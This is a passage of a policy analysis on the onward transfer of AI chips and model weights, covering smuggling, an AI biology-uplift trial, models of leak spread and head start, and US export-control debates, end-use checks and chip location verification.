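These times assume that all the chips are in one well-connected cluster and that the first attempt succeeds. They exclude the experiments that developers run beforehand. If utilisation fell to 20%, all the times in the table would double. Better training methods would shorten them by reducing the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability.

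With a few dozen diverted chips, a recipient who can get the weights can run a very capable model privately or adapt a smaller one. That is too few chips to train a model on the scale of this example in any useful time. Tens of thousands could be enough, if the recipient also had the staff, the building and the electricity. At about 700 watts each, 40,000 H100s draw 28 megawatts before cooling. Epoch's central estimate of smuggling into China is many times larger than 40,000 H100-equivalents, but chips scattered among many buyers cannot easily be used together to train one model.

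The danger of a small diversion of chips depends largely on which models are available to copy. Two smuggled servers become more useful whenever a developer publishes a better model that fits on them, even if no more chips cross a border.

### Can AI supply the missing skill?

A recipient that lacks experienced staff might ask an AI model for help. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe tacit knowledge as a major obstacle to building human expertise into machines. But they note that the boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge moves as people turn some of their skills into explicit procedures, and even into machines. Language models might move it further by answering a beginner's questions as they arise.

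Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no practical experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. Both groups worked for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, without technical instruction from staff.

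The tasks represented the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus was a type common in gene therapy. To complete the core tasks, participants had to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce the virus. Four participants with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five without it (6.6%).

So few people succeeded that the result is very uncertain. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI having cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success from 6.6% to about 12%.

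The other measures suggest that AI helped a little. About 69% of the AI group completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55% of the other group, and on average they finished about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Still, the estimate makes a very large benefit unlikely for these people using these models.

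The participants' experience fits the idea of tacit knowledge fairly well. Models often gave them incorrect DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and beginners could not easily spot these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because viewers can watch someone else's hands.

The trial does not show what later models can do. Most of its models were already available in June 2025, and GPT-5 became available only partway through. Hong and colleagues point out that newer biology tools make fewer errors in analysing sequences, which was one of the main problems their participants had. People may also have become better at using AI since then. On the other hand, a novice working alone would have to equip a laboratory, obtain materials and combine the tasks into one continuous process, none of which the participants had to do.

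The result is also weak evidence about trained scientists, who can recognise a wrong answer and may therefore get more from a model. It is more relevant to a small group of amateurs than to a state weapons programme. Even for a state, advice can replace only part of what is missing. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists some requirements for joining the nuclear powers, including physicists, fissile material, processing plants and institutions that can manage a large construction project. AI might do some of the physicists' work, but the state would still need the plants. Hacking has far fewer physical requirements, so AI advice is likely to remove more of the obstacles to it.

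### What military use adds

To turn a model that works on an engineer's computer into one a soldier can use, a recipient first needs suitable data. A general object detector may perform poorly with a particular drone's infrared camera, or on vehicles that were rare in its training data. Further training on infrared pictures can help, as in the study Kim cites, but the recipient has to collect them, ideally from the places where its forces will fight.

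Engineers then have to connect the model to cameras, radios, weapons and command systems that may come from different manufacturers. Montgomery argues that complex systems are harder to reorganise around a new technology and that armed forces often resist changing them. This may help explain why the Russian military, according to CSIS, had no certified text-analysis AI in operational use even though Russian developers could download Qwen and other capable models.

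Military software also needs maintenance, which can be difficult without the original supplier. During the 1991 Gulf War, an American Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. MacKenzie attributes the failure partly to a software error, but also to mistaken assumptions about how soldiers would operate the system and to delays in delivering corrected software. The Patriot did not use modern AI, and the soldiers had the supplier's support. A further recipient of smuggled equipment may have to find and fix such errors without that support.

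Trained operators matter even when the software works. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew mistook it for an attacker, while the crew of a nearby frigate with less advanced equipment identified it correctly. MacKenzie cites the argument that people who supervise a highly automated system can lose the understanding they would gain from interpreting the information themselves. A recipient that installs AI without changing its training could make faster but worse decisions.

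A supplier can provide some of this missing skill along with the technology, which is why the Missile Technology Control Regime covers "technical assistance", such as instruction and training, as well as goods and documents. *Intangible Transfers of Technology and Software* (Héau and Brockmann, 2024) explains that such assistance often transfers tacit knowledge, and that better communication tools increasingly let instructors provide it remotely. A further recipient with few experts of its own could therefore absorb AI much faster if the supplier also trained its staff.

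## How onward transfer changes total proliferation risk

A government that approves a sale usually asks what the buyer might do with the goods. The argument for also counting later recipients has five premises. A is the supplier, B the first recipient and C a further recipient:

1. The first transfer gives B something it lacked.
2. There is some chance that B passes it on to C, willingly or not.
3. C can turn it into a working capability.
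4. C would not otherwise have had it as soon.
5. C's use of it adds harm.

If all five premises are true, an assessment that stops at B understates the risk of the first transfer. How much it understates the risk depends on how likely the premises are to be true together. If each of the last four has an independent one-in-two chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is one in sixteen. But that chance applies to each possible further recipient, and B may have many.

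### Objections and replies

A's sale adds little to what B can pass on if B could have got an equally good item elsewhere. The nuclear buyers Gheorghe describes could often turn to another seller, and a company that cannot get a closed model can download an open one. Advanced chips, however, often have no equally good alternative. A's sale can also lead B to pass on its old equipment. Khan's network sold Iran centrifuge equipment that Pakistan no longer needed, and a data centre that buys new chips may likewise sell its old ones.

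Most recipients also have good reasons not to share. Montgomery cites a count of at least 14 transfers of sensitive nuclear technology between 1958 and 2002, or about one every three years worldwide. But an employee or a hacker can pass technology on against B's wishes, as the Trenchant case showed. AI chips also have far more buyers than enrichment plants ever did, so even a low rate per buyer could produce many transfers.

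A further recipient may be unable to use what it gets, as Libya was with its centrifuges, but this reduces the risk much less for finished models than for blueprints or large training runs.

The history of the centrifuge offers the best reason to doubt that C needed B. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that even developing countries may already have enough technical ability to enrich uranium. He studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. More than a dozen countries developed centrifuges independently, so Khan's customers could in principle have done the same.

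But Kemp also says that a state must know how to run a research programme, and that Libya, and possibly Iraq, were held back by their own institutions. Even if these states could have built the centrifuge themselves, they might have taken longer. The centrifuge was also an old technology by the time Khan sold it, while the newest AI chips and models are close to the limit of what anyone can make. Kemp's objection will therefore often apply to a model that is several years old but not to one that came out last month.

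Montgomery doubts that the Khan network's transfers added much danger, even where the recipients got the technology. American and British intelligence agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping to Libya, and they could follow the parts aboard the ship BBC China from the factory. Because the customers used the same parts, discovering the network exposed several programmes at once. What investigators learned also helped sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. North Korea, the most capable customer, used plutonium in its first nuclear test in 2006, so Khan's centrifuges did not bring that test forward.

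This is a serious objection to counting every onward transfer as a loss. However, Montgomery accepts that the centrifuges contributed to the size of North Korea's stockpile. Investigators also had factories, ships and distinctive parts to watch. Diverting thousands of chips might leave similar clues, but someone can copy a model without leaving any.

Some further recipients will use the technology well. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) accepts that wider access may spread AI's benefits and reduce the concentration of power, though it mainly argues that slower spread gives developers time to establish safety practices. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) distinguishes between the groups that gain when a developer publishes a model. In the formula, publication adds q × e^(−λt) to a group's expected capability at time t, where q is the model's usefulness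 to the group and λ is the yearly rate at which its members would otherwise find a substitute.

At Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, after one year publication has added 39% of the model's full usefulness for the adversaries (e^(−0.95)) and 50% for the defenders. Opportunistic attackers gain nearly 100% because they have almost no other way to get a comparable model. Whether publication does more harm than good depends on how each group uses its gain.

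A private leak is less likely than publication to help defenders. A broker with stolen weights looks for customers who will pay and keep quiet, and most hospitals and software maintainers would do neither.

### Chips: a fixed stock

If B buys 10,000 chips and passes 4,000 to C, B has 6,000 left. Onward transfer changes who holds the computing power and not how much of it there is. The change in risk is therefore

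number of chips moved × (harm per chip in C's hands − harm per chip in B's hands).

This is zero if B and C are equally dangerous, and negative if B is more dangerous. So for chips, looking only at B understates the risk when they end up with someone more dangerous than B.

A small share of the world's chips can still matter a great deal to the recipient, as smuggled chips do to China.

Onward transfer can increase the total stock of chips if the original recipient orders replacements for the ones it passed on. If Nvidia is already selling every chip it can make, the replacements would otherwise have gone to another customer, so the total stays the same. If Nvidia increases production to meet the extra demand, the total rises.

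C can also use its 4,000 chips to train a model, then give copies to others while keeping the original.

### Copies: the passing rate

The passing rate, R, is the average number of further recipients to which each holder passes the technology. Suppose B holds a model's weights. B passes them to R others on average, each of those passes them to R more, and so on. The expected number of holders, including B, is 1 + R + R² + R³ and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − R) if R is below 1:

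| Passing rate (R) | Expected number of holders | Holders missed by looking only at B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 |

These values are illustrative. There is no good measurement of R for AI models, and making one would be hard. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), authorities might be able to stop further spread if only a limited group had a model's weights, but it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made more copies.

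The formula fails when R is 1 or more, because the sum grows without limit. On average, the number of holders then keeps growing until willing recipients run out, though a given leak can still stop early by chance. Suppose each holder has a 60% chance of passing the file to two others and a 40% chance of keeping it. R is 1.2, but about two thirds of such chains still die out, usually because B or the first few recipients keep the file, while the other third keep growing.

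Unlike in this model, a few holders in a real chain may do most of the passing, as Pakistan did in the star-shaped nuclear networks that *Ringing In Proliferation* describes. Suppose one holder in a hundred passes an AI model to 50 others and the rest pass it to nobody. R is 0.5, so a leak still leads to two holders on average. But 99 leaks in 100 stop at B, while the remaining one leads to about 101 holders on average. Several years without a serious leak would then be weak evidence of how bad the next one could be.

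Holders' decisions are also linked, because a high black-market price encourages all of them to sell and a police crackdown discourages them all. Suppose such conditions make R equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. The formula gives 1.25 holders in the first case and 5 in the second, for an average of about three, whereas applying it to the average R of 0.5 gives two.

The formula works worst for publication, after which there is no longer a chain whose links anyone could count.

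### How many months a leak is worth

If C would have obtained an equivalent model in ten months and B's leak gives it one after four months, the leak is responsible for six months of access. C would have had the model from the tenth month anyway, so the leak affects what C can do after that only through any lasting advantage C built up during the head start.

Commey's model offers a way to estimate this when C has several possible sources. It gives each source a constant yearly rate, whether the source is theft, distillation, C's own research or a competitor's release. The rates add up, and C's average wait in years is 1 divided by the total. B's leakiness can enter the same sum as one more source. If that source has a rate of 0.5 a year, the result depends heavily on what else C has:

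| C's other sources | Average wait without B | Average wait with B | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many (0.95 a year, Commey's rate for sophisticated adversaries) | 13 months | 8 months | About 4 months |
| Few (0.2 a year) | 60 months | 17 months | About 43 months |

The same weakness at B is worth about ten times as much to the recipient with few alternatives. A large state will often have many alternatives and a small armed group few, so the recipients that gain the most time may also be the least able to use it. The practical gain is also less than 43 months, because the model would be badly out of date by the end of that period.

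Adversaries who get a model only slightly earlier can still do damage if defenders are not ready. Braun and Chyba made a similar point about nuclear weapons, arguing that trade among developing countries leaves governments less time to react. Commey calculates the chance that selected defenders put a new model to use before adversaries get an equivalent. Suppose the defenders need about five months on average and get access one year before the developer publishes the model. If adversaries obtain an equivalent at Commey's rate of 0.95, the defenders are first about 70% of the time. If B's leak adds 0.5 to that rate, the defenders' chance falls to about 62%.

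Hacking shows why a few months can matter. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a published Chinese model, GLM-5.3, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

C can also improve a model after receiving it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations* warns that leaked systems can keep becoming more capable, so the total gain may be larger than the head start on the day of the leak.

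### The open-model lag

A recipient that does nothing will eventually be able to download an open model as good as the leaked one. As a first estimate, a leak therefore advances C by however long open models lag behind closed ones, minus the leaked model's age. If the lag is four months and someone steals a model three months after its release, C gains about one month.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better on an index combining many benchmarks. When Epoch instead required the open model's central score to be strictly higher than the closed model's, the lag was six months.

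The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that leading open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months before it. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

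AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released through most of 2025, so the gap appeared to be closing. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag on hacking at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so the higher figure doesn't prove that the gap widened again.

The true lag may be longer than these figures suggest. Epoch notes that leading companies do not always release their best models, and that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise their scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that people who run private tests often use outside hosting services, which may make open models perform worse than they should.

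An average lag is also a poor guide to exceptional models. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. AISI and CAISI later jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. It beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A leak of one of those leading models might therefore put the recipient much more than four to seven months ahead of open models.

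A deeper problem with using the lag as a baseline is that open models may be only a few months behind because their developers have already benefited from onward transfer. For example, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Zhipu had distilled GLM-5.2, the model behind AISI's estimate, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Zhipu did not respond to Axios, and the claim is unproven. GPT-5.5 came out only about two months before GLM-5.2, so its answers could have affected only the last part of GLM-5.2's training. Smuggled chips may also have shortened the lag.

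If leaks did shorten the lag, comparing each new leak with today's lag understates the importance of every leak. Suppose open models would trail by nine months without any leaks, and either of two leaks alone would cut this to four. Stopping only one would leave the lag at four months, because the other would still have its full effect. Each leak therefore appears harmless by itself, although together they shortened the lag by five months.

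The right baseline depends on the decision. A government considering a single sale can reasonably use the observed lag, because the other leaks will happen whatever it does. But if it is considering a policy that would stop many leaks, it needs to know what the lag would be without them, and there is no good estimate of that.

### A worked example: selling chips

Suppose A is considering a sale of 10,000 H100 chips to B, a data-centre company that poses no danger itself. All the inputs here are illustrations:

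- There is a 20% chance that B will divert chips to C.
- If B diverts any, it passes on half of them, or 5,000.
- C gets 80% of those working, or 4,000.
- Without B, C would have needed another year to find the same number elsewhere.

If the diversion happens, C gains 4,000 H100-years of computing power. At a 20% chance of diversion, the expected gain is 800 H100-years. Assessing B alone would have given a risk of zero.

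At 40% of the chips' maximum speed, 4,000 H100-years is about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is more than eight times what Epoch AI estimates Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5, one of the leading open models of early 2026, but only a tenth of what the much larger training run in the previous section would need. C will probably get nothing but has a one-in-five chance of getting enough to train a serious model, so the average of 800 H100-years matches neither outcome.

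Doubling any of these inputs doubles the result, so the most important one is the one with the widest plausible range:

| Input | Low and high values | Expected gain for C (H100-years) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that B diverts chips | 2% to 90% | 80 to 3,600 |
| Share of the chips diverted | 10% to 100% | 160 to 1,600 |
| C's wait without B | 3 months to 2 years | 200 to 1,600 |
| Share that C gets working | 50% to 100% | 500 to 1,000 |

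The chance of diversion affects the result most, changing it by a factor of 45. The low value might apply to an established company with many customers of its own, and the high value might apply to a front company like those in the smuggling cases.

### A worked example: leaked weights

Now suppose A stores the weights of a closed model in a foreign data centre run by B, and B is again harmless. There is a 5% chance that somebody copies the weights and takes them to C. From then on R is 0.5, so the expected number of outside holders, counting C as the first, is two. Seventy percent of them can run the model. An equally good open model would arrive six months after the leak.

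The result can be measured in holder-months, where one holder-month means one capable user has the model one month earlier than it otherwise would. If the holders keep the file private, the expected total is 5% × 2 × 70% × 6, or 0.42 holder-months.

But one of the outside holders might publish the model. If each has a 5% chance of doing so, there is about a 10% chance that at least one will. Suppose publication comes two months after the leak, four months before the open model would have arrived, and that 1,000 people or groups then use the leaked model to do harm. This adds 5% × 10% × 1,000 × 4, or 20 holder-months. Although publication is unlikely, it accounts for about 98% of the total.

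| Input | Low and high values | Expected total (holder-months) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an outside holder publishes | 0% to 50% | 0.4 to 134 |
| Harmful users after publication | 100 to 10,000 | 2.4 to 200 |
| Chance of a leak from B | 1% to 20% | 4 to 82 |
| Time until an equal open model | 3 to 18 months | 5 to 81 |
| Passing rate (R) | 0 to 0.8 | 10 to 43 |
| Share of private holders able to run it | 30% to 100% | 20.2 to 20.6 |

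The chance of publication changes the answer most, by a factor of more than 300. A state that stole the model to gain an advantage might have a chance near the bottom of the range, and a group like the Shadow Brokers, who published the NSA's hacking tool, might have one near the top. R matters in this example mainly because each additional holder might publish the file.

The calculation gives a hostile intelligence agency and an amateur criminal the same weight. If each private holder did as much harm as 100 public users, the private chain would count for 42 instead of 0.42, about twice the contribution from publication.

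A can investigate the most important input for the chip sale before it ships anything, because B's customers, premises and finances help show whether B is a genuine user. The most important input for the weights depends on the intentions of outside holders, whom A may never identify.

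## Refusing, attaching conditions, or supplying widely

A supplier that has estimated the chance of onward transfer still has to decide whether to sell. In the United States, this debate is mostly about AI chips. Some policymakers want the government to refuse risky sales, some would allow them under conditions, and others want American companies to sell as widely as possible. Some combine these positions, such as Brian Mast, who wants to refuse China the best chips and track the ones that go elsewhere.

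### The case for refusal

Refusal has supporters in Congress from both parties, including the Republicans Mast, Rick Crawford and Jim Banks and the Democrats Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren. The argument for refusal is that the American government fully controls only the first sale. Afterwards, a buyer can resell the chips, rent them out or use them to train a model that others can copy. Crawford and Mast named smuggling, distillation and remote access as China's methods in a statement published by the House Intelligence Committee (2026), and called for "ending Beijing's access to U.S. and allied technology".

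Refusal also avoids relying on promises from Chinese companies. China's strategy of military-civil fusion uses civilian technology to modernise the armed forces, so a chip sold to an online retailer could help the military even if the retailer meant to keep its promise.

Mast wants the government to treat advanced chips much as it treats weapons. His AI Overwatch Act would set two thresholds of chip performance, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Exporters would need a licence to sell chips above the lower threshold and could not sell chips above the higher one to countries of concern. Congress could also block individual licences. Mast's committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026.

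One objection to refusal is that China will build whatever it cannot buy. Supporters of refusal therefore also want to restrict the machines that make chips. A companion bill, the Match Act, would limit what toolmakers such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan can sell to China.

### The case for conditions

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defends sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China "under controlled conditions" in a statement from the bureau. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, backs a different kind of condition, under which exporters would verify where their chips are.

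A licensed buyer has a reason not to resell its chips, because the government could then refuse it the next generation and the manufacturer could withhold repairs. The application also gives officials the buyer's name, the number of chips and their location, none of which they would know if the buyer used a smuggler. Good conditions would reduce the chance that the buyer diverts chips, which mattered more than any other input in the earlier calculation of the risk from a chip sale.

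This works only if officials are likely to notice a breach and the buyer expects them to act on it.

### The case for wide supply

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed Mast's bill. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for exporting the "full AI technology stack", from chips to models and standards, to every country willing to join an American alliance, as Miller & Chevalier describe. It also calls for stronger enforcement against diversion.

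Supporters of wide supply expect it to create dependence. A country that builds its data centres around Nvidia's chips and trains its engineers on Nvidia's software would find it expensive to switch, so an American threat to cut off supplies would carry some weight. If Washington refuses to supply the country, it may buy from Huawei instead, leaving the United States with no control over the first transfer or anything that happened later. According to Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips*, opponents of an earlier bill to give American customers priority similarly argued that overzealous controls would drive partners to rivals.

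Some supporters extend this argument to China itself. The Congressional Research Service summarises their view that sales could make Chinese companies more reliant on American ones. It also reports the counterargument that such sales would fill gaps in China's own supply, and notes that Chinese policy already favours self-reliance.

### How end-use checks work

BIS enforces conditions partly through end-use checks. In a pre-licence check, officials establish before shipment that the buyer is genuine. In a post-shipment verification, an export control officer visits the buyer to confirm that the goods are there and that the buyer is using them as promised. BIS rates the result as favourable, unfavourable or unverified. The unverified rating covers cases where the officer could not find the buyer or get into the building.

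The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 were pre-licence checks. The other 1,786 took place after the goods had left, when BIS could only respond to a bad result by punishing the buyer or refusing future sales.

Officers stationed abroad made about 88% of the checks. According to a House bill reproduced by Congress.wiki, BIS had only 11 such officers in 2025, who often covered several countries each. If that number held all year, each officer made almost 150 checks on average, or about three a week. At that pace, an officer would struggle to test thousands of servers in a large data centre.

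The most detailed evidence on post-shipment checks concerns China and Hong Kong. In fiscal year 2024, BIS selected 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports for a check, or about one in 10,000, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). That rate understates how closely BIS watches sensitive goods, because the total appears to include ordinary exports and BIS targets high-risk shipments.

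Targeted checks are much more likely than random ones to reach diverted shipments. If a company diverts 20 shipments and BIS checks one shipment in 10,000 at random, the chance that it visits at least one of them is about 0.2%. If BIS instead checks one in ten shipments to suspicious new buyers, the chance is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). But a visit helps only if the inspector can tell real equipment from replicas like the dummy servers in the Supermicro case.

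BIS also did not always finish the checks it had selected. Of 642 checks planned over five years, auditors found 99 still open in the tracking system, including 23 that nobody had carried out. Most of the other 76 had taken place, but staff had not rated the results or sent them to a supervisor. Half of those 76 had been open for more than a year. As a result, BIS had not put the Chinese parties in 13 unsatisfactory checks on its watch list and had not opened preliminary investigations in five cases.

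Managers learned about the backlog from the auditors, partly because the tracking system cannot alert anyone to an overdue check. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations and has since followed up on the 13 cases. The backlog is a management problem that BIS can fix at modest cost, so it does not prove that conditions are unenforceable. Because of it, though, a Chinese buyer could fail a check without consequences until 2026.

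### The record for exported arms

The United States has monitored exported weapons for much longer, through a State Department programme called Blue Lantern. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, more than a third of the cases the programme closed in the 2024 fiscal year were unfavourable, as were slightly under a third in 2025. These figures cover only the transactions that officials chose to examine, and an unfavourable result need not mean that anyone diverted a weapon. They still suggest that officials who look in the right places find many problems, including some they can catch before shipment.

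BIS has had more trouble with firearms, many of which moved from the State Department's control to its own in 2020. It used employees of another Commerce Department agency for some checks but gave them no guidance. GAO, Congress's audit agency, concluded that BIS could not be confident that these employees were suitably qualified or conducting the checks impartially.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) found similar weaknesses in a separate audit of controls on Russia and Belarus. BIS had no detailed procedures for end-use checks, and its specialists did not always take the steps needed to hold suspected violators accountable.

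Conditions on onward transfer should be easier to enforce for weapons than for AI chips, because weapons buyers are often governments that want spare parts and more weapons later. A front company for chip smugglers may need to exist only until it takes delivery.

### Money and staff

BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, while its funded positions rose from 403 to 585, according to GAO. Much of the recent money went to enforcing controls on Russia and to a new office for protecting American communications networks. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many people it needs.

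For 2026 the administration asked for a much larger increase. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requested about $239 million for defence-related activities, which include most enforcement, compared with about $117 million in 2024. The request does not show what Congress provided, but BIS reports a "major ramp-up" in enforcement staff during 2026.

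Penalties have risen faster than staff numbers. BIS counts about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024. One settlement, with the design-software company Cadence, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties. Indictments are a steadier measure of enforcement effort, and they rose from 112 to 162.

The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would use informants to supplement inspections, but the House has not yet passed it. A whistleblower could receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. For a fine the size of Cadence's, the whistleblower would receive at least $9.5 million. An employee who packs servers into unmarked boxes knows more than a visiting inspector, and the payment might be enough to persuade that employee to come forward.

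### How chip location verification works

An inspector can visit a data centre only occasionally, but software can check a chip's location every day. One method uses the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a question, and the chip sends back an answer signed with a secret key that only it holds. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the greatest possible distance is

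distance ≤ 200 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2).

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,000 kilometres of that server. It could be in Malaysia but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a response from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a response but cannot speed it up, so forwarding the request from Singapore to a chip in China would fail the test.

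A slow answer proves much less, because a congested network might have caused the delay. The method also works badly near a border. Northern Vietnam is so close to southern China that only extremely fast answers to a server in Hanoi could distinguish the two.

The secret key matters as much as the timing, because without it someone could pass off an ordinary computer as the chip. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence system can cryptographically confirm the identity of Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but not those of the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

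Nvidia has said that it estimates a chip's location from network delays and data the chip reports (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). The customer installs software that sends readings to a service Nvidia runs. Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will verify locations during a government audit.

Nvidia and other members of an industry group once called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On November 30, 2026, three days before Jensen Huang's Senate hearing, the company announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence at "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. Nvidia also promised physical inspections after delivery, but has not disclosed any penalties for refusing to cooperate, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

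The requirement addresses an important weakness in the earlier, voluntary version. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that a smuggler could decline to install the software. But a front company that claims to buy servers for its own use may still fall outside the rule because it is not a neocloud. At the time of the announcement, the software covered just over 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number that Epoch estimates smugglers moved into China in two years.

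### What location can and cannot show

Verification would be most useful against staged inspections. Dummy servers cannot respond correctly to a challenge that requires a real chip's key, and an inspector could compare the responses with the buyer's invoices. Verification could also have helped with Megaspeed. Huang said in November that Nvidia had counted all of Megaspeed's GPUs, although press reports described tens of thousands as unaccounted for. A dated list of which chips had responded, and from where, would let an outside auditor check his claim.

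A chip without power or a network connection cannot respond. BIS could treat a missing response as a reason to visit, but by then the chip might already be in China. Nvidia says its software cannot switch chips off, so the smuggler would still have working hardware even if a diversion were confirmed.

The system also shows where a chip is but not who benefits from it, so governments would still need customer records to enforce the November 2026 rule on remote access.

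### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Manufacturers would have to report credible information about diversion, and the department would study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

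The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026. In a statement from the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026), Mast argued that the United States should export such chips only if it can be confident that the Chinese military will not get them.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by December 4, congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act in the final version of the annual defence bill. None of them was law yet, because Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century, and the president had to sign it.

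Much would then depend on how BIS wrote the rules. "Inventory monitoring" could mean collecting a signed response from every chip or having the buyer fill in a spreadsheet.

### H200 sales to China

The January 2026 rule on H200 sales is the clearest example of selling to a risky buyer under conditions. It replaced a presumption that BIS would refuse a licence with case-by-case review. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the conditions, some of which are much easier to verify than others:

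| Condition | What it does about onward transfer | How BIS could check it |
|---|---|---|
| China and Macau receive no more than half the computing power that American customers have received from the same product | Limits how much a buyer could pass on | The manufacturer's sales records |
| An American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment | Nothing; it confirms the chip's performance | The laboratory's certificate |
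| The buyer screens its customers and names remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran | Discourages rental to military users | Mostly the buyer's own records |
| Cloud companies do not give model weights to undisclosed users without permission | Restricts copying directly | Very hard to check |

The two conditions that BIS can check most reliably do not address onward transfer of the chips or models, and the conditions that do address it depend heavily on the buyer's honesty.

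The rule also treats a Chinese company differently depending on where it wants its chips. The company can get a case-by-case review for H200s in a data centre in China, but BIS presumes that it should refuse the same chips for the company's own data centre in Malaysia, even though American officials can probably inspect a site there more easily. BIS also still presumes that it should refuse re-exports to China and transfers within it.

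In November 2026 Mast released the licensing records. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) reports that companies sought permission to send 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that BIS approved 879,868 of them. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* lists approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Together they account for about 31% of the approved chips, which Chris McGuire called "astonishing". The Commerce Department replied that its rule contained significant national security requirements.

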